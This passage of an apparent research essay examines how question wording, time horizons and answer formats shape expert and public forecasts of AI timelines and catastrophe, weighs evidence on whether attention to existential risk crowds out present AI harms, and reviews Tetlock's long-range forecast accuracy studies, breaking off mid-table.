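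### Asking for a year instead of a probability

AI Impacts' other experiment on time had a much clearer result. It randomly assigned half of the respondents to fixed-years questions and half to fixed-probabilities questions. The fixed-years group estimated the probability that HLMI would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. The fixed-probabilities group estimated how many years it would take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves within each group. The average curve reached 50% after 34 years (about 2057) in the fixed-years group and after 17 years (about 2040) in the fixed-probabilities group.

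In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found this gap in the raw answers, so curve-fitting didn't create it. People asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the probability within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and the median reached 50% only for the 40-year date.

Suppose a government office had decided in 2023 to prepare for any AI capability with at least an even chance of arriving within 20 years. Based on the fixed-probabilities answers, it would have prepared for HLMI and every risk that depends on it, such as mass unemployment or loss of control. It would have left all of these out if it had used the fixed-years answers. However, the cut-off exaggerates the effect of the wording. If a disaster has a 10% chance of following soon after HLMI, multiplying by the raw medians of 50% and 30% gives it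 a probability of about 5% or 3% within the window. That difference is real, but it hardly justifies preparing in one case and doing nothing in the other.

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, experts gave later forecasts when asked how likely an event was by a fixed year than when asked in what year it would reach a fixed probability. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) found in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that this choice of format affected the answers to all the prediction questions in 2016, as well as in pilot studies. Nobody has established which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

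One likely cause is that a fixed-probabilities question assumes the event will eventually become 90% likely, so someone who thinks it may never happen has no natural answer. AI Impacts accepted "never" and coded it as 100 million years, but few people wrote it, probably because the survey gave them a blank for a number of years.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict the earlier AI Impacts result. The survey asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view. Respondents were randomly assigned to the same two question formats, and a curve was fitted to each person's answers. The year in which the curves reached 50% did not differ significantly between the formats (p = 0.88).

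Their raw medians still differ by format. Researchers who had to give a probability for 2100 said 70%, while those who had to name a year for 90% said 2100. In the public sample, the median was 60% by 2100 with fixed dates and 90% by 2075 with fixed probabilities. In both cases, as in AI Impacts' results, fixed dates produced more cautious forecasts. Dreksler and colleagues warn that respondents couldn't choose "never" in the fixed-probabilities version, which may have made those answers too early. For 2034, however, researchers given a fixed date said 25%, a little higher than a straight line between the other group's answers of 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. So the format may change how quickly people think the probability rises, even where it has no detectable effect on the midpoint.

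The description of the event can matter more than either format. AI Impacts asked some people about HLMI, which concerns all *tasks*, and others about full automation of labour, which concerns all *occupations*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a gap of almost 70 years is hard to justify. Part of it may be legitimate, since only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the labour question came after several questions about particular jobs.

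### Whether people adjust for the length of the period

Psychologists call it scope insensitivity when judgements barely respond to the size of the thing judged. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner describe a version that concerns time. The psychologist Barbara Mellers tested how forecasters in a geopolitical tournament judged the chance that Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria would fall. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for the next three months and 41% for the next six. Taken literally, these answers mean that if the regime survived the first three months, its chance of falling in the following three was under 2%.

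On the Assad question, superforecasters gave 15% for three months and 24% for six. A constant hazard would have turned 15% into 28%, so their answers were close to coherent, and a slightly falling hazard would explain the difference. Because practised forecasters adjusted for the window on a question of current affairs, it is more plausible that AI researchers overlooked the words "within the next 100 years". But this doesn't show that they did, since extending a century to all of time may matter very little for AI, while doubling a three-month window should matter for Assad.

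Other experiments gave people the risk and varied only the period used to express it. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein told some people that a single car trip carries a risk of about 1 in 3.5 million for death and 1 in 100,000 for a disabling injury. They told others that a lifetime of about 40,000 trips carries a risk of 1% for death and 33% for a disabling injury. Of those who saw the single-trip figures, 10% expected to wear seat belts more often, compared with 39% of those who saw the lifetime figures.

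AI forecasts can be reworded in the same way. For a scenario of rapid AI progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. A newspaper could report this as 5% by 2050 or as about 0.2% a year, and the seat belt study suggests that readers would worry more about the 5% figure.

A shorter period can cause more worry than a longer one. In *When a Day Means More than a Year* (2004), Chandran and Menon found that people felt more at risk from a disease when they read that it strikes people "every day" than when they read "every year". A day made the threat seem closer and more concrete. The seat belt study gave a much larger number for the longer period, while this study gave no number that increased with the period. A long horizon may therefore increase concern when people see the accumulated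 probability, and reduce it when they see only a distant date.

Trope and Liberman's construal level theory could explain the second effect. It holds that people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete detail. If so, the World Economic Forum's respondents might picture different AI harms over two years than over ten.

The theory's experimental record is too mixed to rely on heavily here. Žeželj and Jokić (2014) ran four replication studies on whether distance changes moral judgements, and found no systematic effect of distance in time. Calderon and colleagues (2020) repeated two experiments that had reported more abstract thinking about unlikely events. They found no effect, with 115 and 120 participants compared with 20 and 34 in the originals. Neither team tested whether a later date changes the probability people give to a catastrophe, and none of the experiments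 on seat belts, disease or construal used AI experts.

### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of wording on extinction forecasts came from changing the answer format and adding examples of unlikely events, while the date stayed the same. For a report on the Forecasting Research Institute's existential risk tournament, Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. In a follow-up, the researchers first listed the odds of some unlikely events, such as 1 in 300,000 for death by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000.

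Two things changed at once, so it is hard to know what caused the fall. The lightning example may have pulled answers towards tiny numbers, or the percentage format may have pulled them towards whole numbers between 1 and 100. The odds format alone seems to have a smaller effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%", so someone expressing a given level of worry might choose somewhat longer odds than the equivalent percentage, but surely not 750,000 times longer.

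People disagree about whether experts are swayed as easily. In a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, argued that the effect was probably smaller in the tournament because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages.

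Grace makes a different argument in the FAQ. A person who really means 0.0001% but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many AI researchers also gave answers well above 10%, which can't all be clumsy attempts to express a tiny chance. This is convincing only if each respondent has a real number in mind. Some may just sense that extinction is unlikely but worth worrying about, and 5% is a conventional way to say so. They might find "1 in 10,000" just as natural if the form suggested it. Grace also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI's effects give similar or somewhat higher numbers, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that these researchers may have thought about it because they were worried.

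A better test would randomly assign AI researchers to answer in percentages or odds, each with and without the lightning example. The test would matter most for short horizons, where the probabilities are smallest. Under slow progress, the panel's median for an AI catastrophe rose from 0.08% by 2030 to 2% by 2100, a 25-fold increase. If respondents had felt they must use whole numbers above zero, they would have reported the same beliefs as 1% and 2%. A reader would then conclude that the horizon hardly matters, because the answer format had hidden most of its effect.

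### The dispute over the panel's scenarios

In late 2025, the wording of another question from the same panel led to a public argument. The Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It then asked what percentage of the panel's members would choose each scenario as the best match for reality at that date. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the Institute reported that experts saw a 23% chance of it.

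Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. For example, a forecaster might give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Another forecaster might be certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 26% of the panel will call it rapid. Both would answer 26%, although only the first sees any chance that progress will clearly be rapid.

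The Institute accepted the point and changed its report. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the revised report says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The Institute's researchers defended the question itself, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, whereas anyone can count votes and score the forecasts. They also said the error had no large effect on the report's main findings.

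The critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher. Since the list offered nothing slower, it may have led respondents to expect more from AI. The researchers replied that forecasters only had to choose the *best* match, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. But if respondents can disagree about whether a scenario has already happened, that is a problem for any forecast that depends on it.

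The voting problem doesn't affect the panel's catastrophe forecasts, because forecasters assumed that a scenario had come true. But to combine the forecasts for slow and rapid progress into one overall risk, we would need a probability for each scenario, and the 23% can't be used as one.

### Questions that make the date count

The simplest improvement is to ask each respondent about several dates, so that researchers can check whether the answers are coherent. AI Impacts did this and removed the answers of 196 people, about 7% of its sample, whose probabilities fell as the date got later. However, seeing the dates together shows respondents that their numbers should rise. Someone who would have said 5% for any single date may write 1%, 3% and 5% to look consistent, and researchers could mistake these answers for a considered view of how the risk develops.

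To avoid this, researchers can give each person one date, chosen at random, before showing any others. They can then use the first answers to test whether people respond to dates, and the later ones to see how each person spreads the risk over time. A survey would need about 2,500 respondents for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.8 points, the same as the difference between AI Impacts' dated and undated questions. Comparing ten years with a hundred should take far fewer respondents, if experts think the risk differs much between the two.

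Fitting a probability curve to each person's answers lets researchers estimate probabilities for dates they never asked about, and combine fixed-years with fixed-probabilities answers. AI Impacts used gamma curves, which have two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. Adamczewski explains that such a curve can pass through any two of a respondent's three points, but usually not all three. When the fit was poor, AI Impacts' method also tended to miss the 10% or 90% point. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the probability on the fitted curve was 99.98%. Adamczewski's more flexible curves pass through every point and barely change the overall forecast, but such errors could be serious for catastrophes, where most answers are near zero.

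A gamma curve also always climbs to 100% in the end. That may be acceptable for a technology that most people expect to arrive, but not for extinction. A more suitable model is

P(T) = (1 − π) × F(T)

where π is the chance that the event never happens, and F(T) is the chance that it happens by time T if it happens at all. Dreksler and colleagues asked for π directly. The median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will never have subjective experience, and the median member of the public gave 25%.

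AI Impacts' mean answers were 16.2% with no date and 14.4% for the next century. Under the model, π is then 83.8%, and F(100), the share of the risk that falls before 2123, is 14.4 ÷ 16.2, or about 89%. But the model would give almost the same result if every respondent had ignored the date.

Offering percentages and odds side by side would help with very small probabilities. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends using several formats together and advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators. A form could show 0.08% as 8 in 10,000 and 2% as 200 in 10,000, so that the change between dates is easy to see. The researcher still has to choose the denominator, and respondents may give lower probabilities when it is in the millions than when it is in the hundreds.

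## Whether attention to distant catastrophe displaces attention to present harms

Some critics of AI risk forecasts worry more about the effects of discussing the forecasts than about their accuracy. They fear that the time regulators spend on extinction by 2100 is taken from present harms such as wrongful arrests and deepfakes. If so, a longer forecasting horizon has a drawback even when the forecasts are accurate.

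### The displacement argument

The argument is that attention and money for AI's problems are limited, and talk of distant catastrophe draws a good deal of both, so less is left for present harms.

Blake Richards and colleagues defend the first premise in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that institutions, like people, have finite attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender focus on the second premise in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They accuse corporate labs of using weak research to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios, while AI already contributes to discrimination in housing, policing and health care. *Humanity in the Age of AI* quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, as saying in November 2025 that unemployment,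 surveillance and disinformation from AI are "already killing us today".

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, but they think the comparison with present harms is unfair. If someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by a practically infinite number of future lives, the result will outweigh any present harm. A bigger budget wouldn't help, because the same calculation would justify spending the extra money on preventing extinction too.

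This is a fair objection to people who rank causes that way, but people can worry about AI catastrophe without counting future generations. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050, assuming rapid AI progress. That amounts to an expected loss of at least 40 million lives, many of them people alive today.

The reverse complaint is that a focus on present harms crowds out preparation for catastrophe. A forum post, *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, lists several versions of it, including that extinction would affect everyone and that laws already cover present harms while few rules address extinction-level threats. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price objects to a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about AI doomsday, and asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk.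 If attention is limited, a focus on present harms also takes attention away from catastrophic risks. Which loss of attention is worse depends on how likely and how severe the harms are, and the displacement argument doesn't address either.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found the displacement argument largely unsupported. They took four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk, such as more hype and investment, and asked whether each effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT could easily explain both the investment and the fear of AI. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the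 verdict isn't neutral, but they were still right to ask about causes.

### What people think after reading about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on members of the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance.

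Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group's headlines presented AI as an existential threat, another's covered its immediate harms, and the third's covered its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they judged whether AI would cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. In the second, they judged how likely the outcome was within the next ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study used all three measures. The table gives the effects of the catastrophe headlines.

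| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
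| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would seldom produce an effect this large. The adjustment accounts for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three studies, since a few of that many tests would look significant by chance.

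The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed level or rose slightly. The exception was in the second study, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42, a change that just missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. The third study found a small rise. From its unadjusted P value of 0.45, we calculate a 95% confidence interval for the change of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so a drop as large as the second study's is unlikely. The two results also differ by more than chance would usually produce. Perhaps the British participants reacted differently, or perhaps the results differed because people in the second study rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while people in the third rated all of them.

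In the text, Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction, which fits these numbers better than the flat denial in their title. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites their article to argue that the distraction claim is untrue and that fears about AI tend to reinforce each other. The first study's rise of 0.18 supports the second claim, but the third study's results are too weak to confirm it.

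In all groups of the third study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones but gave both about the same score for impact. Since it is hard to believe that people consider misinformation as bad as the end of humanity, the impact scores were probably similar because both were high enough that a ten-point scale had little room to separate them.

The rating scale also allowed participants to be very worried about every risk. The displacement argument is about limited resources such as budgets, staff and parliamentary time, and nobody in these experiments had to choose between risks. The participants were members of the public who had read five headlines, whereas the critics are mostly concerned about regulators and researchers who have heard about extinction for years. Hoes seems aware of these limits, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion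 of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The experiments didn't test the effect of a longer horizon either. Participants judged the likelihood of every kind of harm over the same next ten years, so the experiments compared kinds of harm rather than near and distant dates. To test the horizon, researchers would describe the same catastrophe to everyone, dating it 2028 for some participants and 2100 for others, and then have them divide a fixed budget.

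### Coverage, money and laws

Newspapers have limited space, so their coverage is a better test of the first two premises. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used GPT-4o to find and sort the harms reported in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of the articles, while societal risks, including job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6%. Legal and rights-related risks appeared in 32.9%. GPT-4o often disagreed with human coders about categories, but probably not often enough to account for the sevenfold gap between societal and existential risks.

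Talk of extinction took up only a small share of the news, so if it crowded out other harms, it did so with little coverage. Campaigners have also struggled to hold the public's attention by talking about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, report that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. Concern about AI rises more in response to messages about jobs, relationships or mental health.

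The share of coverage given to present harms isn't enough to tell whether extinction warnings displaced any of it. Suppose newspapers run 100 stories a month about AI harms, 90 of them about present ones. A wave of extinction warnings then raises the total to 300, of which 180 are about present harms. Their share has dropped from 90% to 60%, but their number has doubled. Even so, we can't rule out from either figure that newspapers would have run 250 stories about present harms without the warnings.

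The evidence on money has the same problem. Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This is good evidence that worry about future AI attracts money, but it doesn't show that groups working on AI's present harms lost any, because Open Philanthropy also funds global health and might have spent the money there instead.

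Some of those groups were getting more money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after warnings about extinction were widely reported, the foundation gave the group another $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. So the worst version of the third premise, in which funders abandon work on present harms, looks wrong for 2023, though a slower shift would have taken longer to appear.

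Swoboda and colleagues find the same pattern in legislation. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The Biden administration's executive order on AI, since revoked, dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Loi and colleagues look at who gets to advise politicians. In 2022 a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Concern about the far future could influence an agenda in this way, but Loi and colleagues don't name a measure on present harms that failed because of it.

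*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still treats the effects of attention to distant catastrophe on funding, expertise and regulation as an open question. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Individual projects surely compete to some extent, since a researcher who spends a year on one problem can't spend that year on another. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and toxic language from training data, which may do nothing to stop an advanced system from pursuing its own goals. But some measures help with both present harms and future risks. In *Time*, volunteers who had worked on a 2023 statement about extinction risk pointed out that independent audits have already exposed bias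 in facial recognition and could also catch systems that evade human control.

### What AI researchers say worries them

Few AI researchers in a University College London survey named existential risk as their greatest worry, which suggests that talk of distant catastrophe has not taken over their attention. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 and received 4,260 usable responses, about 4% of those invited, between 20 June and 22 July 2024. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people wrote an answer, and 3.4% of them mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

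The 3.4% figure for existential risk depends partly on how the researchers sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). These categories overlap because an answer could have up to three codes, but together with existential risk they could cover as many as 12% of respondents, slightly more than the largest single category. Combining categories would also raise the total for present harms, since nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some kind of misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Only a minority worry about catastrophe on any count, though perhaps more than 3.4%.

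The question of what worries people about "AI" has no date, which may have favoured current harms. In mid-2024, the word would have made most researchers think of the chatbots and image generators they knew. Some respondents still looked ahead, to mass unemployment or the "eventual disempowerment of humans". Critics make a similar complaint about the AI Impacts survey. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in it and later regretted it, told Scientific American that its extinction questions don't specify when the AI would exist, and called such vague notions a "smokescreen" that hides more urgent issues.

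Asking for a single worry also misses people's other worries. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance, the median in AI Impacts' survey, and still be most worried about misinformation, which is happening already. Open questions are good for finding out what comes to mind unprompted, but Rethink Priorities notes in *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) that the choice between an open question and a list of items to rate depends on what the researcher wants to know. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers and AI researchers to work on harms that are already of public concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Their survey alone can't support that, because it didn't ask respondents how likely or how bad they thought those future risks were.

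A better test would randomly add "over the next two years" or "by 2100" to the question. If existential risk rose from 3% to, say, 15% with the later date, the 3% would largely reflect the period people had in mind. Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel gave most of its 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, which is reason to doubt that experts see catastrophe only in the far future.

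O'Donovan and colleagues also report a comparison that counts against displacement. Respondents could name only one main worry. Among those who believed AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of disbelievers. Believers were also more likely to name privacy, a present harm (5% compared with 2%). The topic they mentioned less was hype. A survey can't show that one belief caused the other, but belief in AGI doesn't seem to have displaced concern about privacy.

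Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI "is too far away to be worth worrying about", so at least 19% agreed with both. The two views can be consistent, because Field defines AGI as AI that outperforms the best human scientists, and AI could cause a catastrophe long before it reaches that level.

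In Field's data, respondents disagree more about what AI is than about when things will happen. One cluster sees AI as a tool that people can switch off, and the other sees it as an agent that may resist. Some respondents knew safety concepts such as instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. These respondents were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suspects that unfamiliarity causes some of the scepticism, but the causation could equally run the other way, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. The correlation was also weak, at −0.23, and a short reading on AI safety barely changed anyone's mind. Most of the safety researchers came from the same fellowship programme that supported Field's work, so the clusters may be less distinct elsewhere.

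### What "near-term" and "long-term" leave out

Both sides often call present harms "near-term" and catastrophe "long-term". *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) shows that these labels combine four things: when a harm would happen, how capable the AI would have to be, how certain the harm is, and how severe it is. A "long-term" risk is supposed to be distant, dependent on advanced AI, speculative and extreme, but many risks fit neither label.

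| | A faulty AI system sets off a nuclear strike | Reliance on AI erodes professional skills |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Could happen next year | Builds up over decades |
| AI required | Roughly today's | Roughly today's |
| Certainty | Very unlikely in any one year | Fairly likely |
| Severity | Catastrophic | Mild |

The nuclear accident could happen soon, though it is as severe as the risks usually classed as long-term. Richards and colleagues, who want attention to return to present concerns, use a similar example and argue that flawed, not very intelligent AI is more likely than superintelligence to cause such a disaster. An official who assumes that any catastrophe is decades away would have no good reason for leaving this one off a list of risks for the next two years.

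The horizon also affects these two harms differently. Suppose the accident has a 0.01% chance of happening each year, and professionals lose 1% of their remaining skill each year. Extending the horizon from two years to thirty raises the accident's probability from 0.02% to 0.3% but doesn't change its severity. The loss of skill is certain in this example, and its size grows from 2% to 26%. A survey that measures only *whether* a harm will happen misses most of that growth.

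### Catastrophes that build up from smaller harms

One of Field's respondents said the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk is that it comes from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops the idea of accumulating harms in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A *decisive* risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller disruptions, including manipulation, surveillance, loss of trust and economic instability. These disruptions interact and wear down a society's resilience until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

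*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that the harms of existing AI can magnify other existential risks. Even Loi and colleagues use a version of this argument, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weakened democracies fail to coordinate, and the world then cannot deal with existential threats.

If this is right, some of the money spent on present harms also helps prevent catastrophe, and the two sides are competing for less money than they think. A short assessment window would also be especially misleading, because the damage that leads to collapse begins in the first year, when the risk of collapse is almost zero. Suppose the yearly hazard of collapse starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points a year as damage accumulates. The probability of collapse by year T is then 1 − exp(−0.0005 × T²), which is 0.2%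 after two years, 4.9% after ten and 36% after thirty. Extending the window from two years to ten multiplies the cumulative hazard by 25, whereas with a constant hazard it would multiply it by only five.

The weakness of accumulative accounts is that they require every step to lead to the next. If each of the three steps in Loi and colleagues' chain had a 50% chance of following from the one before, human rights violations would lead to the final step only 12.5% of the time. Societies also repair themselves through new laws and habits, so damage doesn't necessarily accumulate. And a harm can be serious without contributing to collapse. Wrongful arrests, for example, are a good reason to regulate facial recognition even if they don't make human extinction more likely.

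## How fast forecasts lose accuracy as the horizon lengthens

A thirty-year estimate of AI risk is useful only if people can forecast that far ahead with some skill. Few researchers have tested the accuracy of such long-range forecasts, because the results take decades to arrive. The best evidence comes from forecasts the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 about nuclear weapons and national borders.

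### Twenty-five years of nuclear weapons and borders

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. For each of 21 potential nuclear powers, they gave the probability that it would declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The last of the 25-year deadlines passed in 2022.

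Participants counted as experts if they had spent much of their career on the subject or, in 1997, had written about it. There were 15 experts on proliferation across the two years and 9 on borders. The rest were well-educated generalists. Tetlock chose both topics because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. Over 25 years, the event asked about happened in 12% of the proliferation questions and 23% of the border questions.

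| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Proliferation, generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Proliferation, benchmark | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, benchmark | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The benchmark is the score of an imaginary forecaster who knows how often such events will happen in each period but nothing about individual countries. This is a demanding standard because nobody could have known those frequencies in advance.

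Experts forecast proliferation more accurately than generalists did, but they had no advantage on borders, even at short range. As the horizon lengthened, errors grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for proliferation.

Some of the growth in error occurs because more of the events happen in 25 years than in five, and *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains that part of every Brier score depends only on how often the events happen. This doesn't explain the difference between the topics, because the benchmark's error grew by 0.08 on both, while the experts' error grew by 0.03 on proliferation and 0.09 on borders. On borders, the experts' error was a third lower than the benchmark's at five years, but only about an eighth lower at 25.

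A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), uses the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on how common the events are. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On proliferation, the experts' AUC fell from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, and the generalists' from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Nuclear experts were therefore better at telling events from non-events 25 years ahead than forecasters were on borders five years ahead.

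These results depend on very few cases. All the proliferation events involved India, Pakistan or North Korea. Experts gave these countries an average 71–75% chance of proliferating over 25 years, while generalists gave them 51–54%. Experts also gave Iran a 52% chance, but it did not become a declared nuclear power. When Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if it had, the experts' lead grew slightly. It is also hard to establish a link between expertise and slower loss of accuracy from only two topics, since they differ in many other ways. The researchers admit that they made long-range forecasting look easier by asking about slow-moving subjects in a fairly calm period of history.

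Like the ordinary forecasters who judged the Assad regime's chances, these forecasters adjusted their probabilities too little for longer periods, at least when they gave an event a 10% chance or more within five years. Proliferation experts, the most accurate group, were also the most coherent, since their forecasts came closest to what a constant hazard implies.

### The last year before a question closes

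Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project identified the first superforecasters. Most of its forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser reproduces an unpublished chart of the project's accuracy (measured by AUC) by the number of days left before a question closed. About 375 days out, regular forecasters did roughly no better than chance, while superforecasters did much better and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Just before closing, both groups were almost perfect.

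According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead, so the difference between the two groups was larger than the effect of 200 extra days. Muehlhauser thinks the chart is compatible with superforecasters' accuracy falling fairly slowly beyond a year, but it isn't enough to confirm this. Most of the project's questions were short-term, so the 375-day results probably come from a small and perhaps unusual set of questions.

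The AUC measures only how well forecasters rank events by likelihood, although Muehlhauser loosely describes it as how often they were on the right side of 50%. Someone who gives 20% to every event that happens and 10% to every event that doesn't has a perfect AUC of 1, even though every forecast is below 50%. A forecaster could therefore rank distant risks correctly while giving probabilities that are far too high or too low. This matters for risk lists because a government that multiplies probability by severity needs accurate probabilities.

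### Why long-range forecasts can look more accurate

Public forecasting data seem to show accuracy improving as the horizon lengthens. The table covers 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record forecasts and later mark whether the events happened.

| Time from forecast to resolution | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
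| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

The likely explanation is that people asked easier questions about the distant future. This example uses invented numbers:

| | Short range | Long range |
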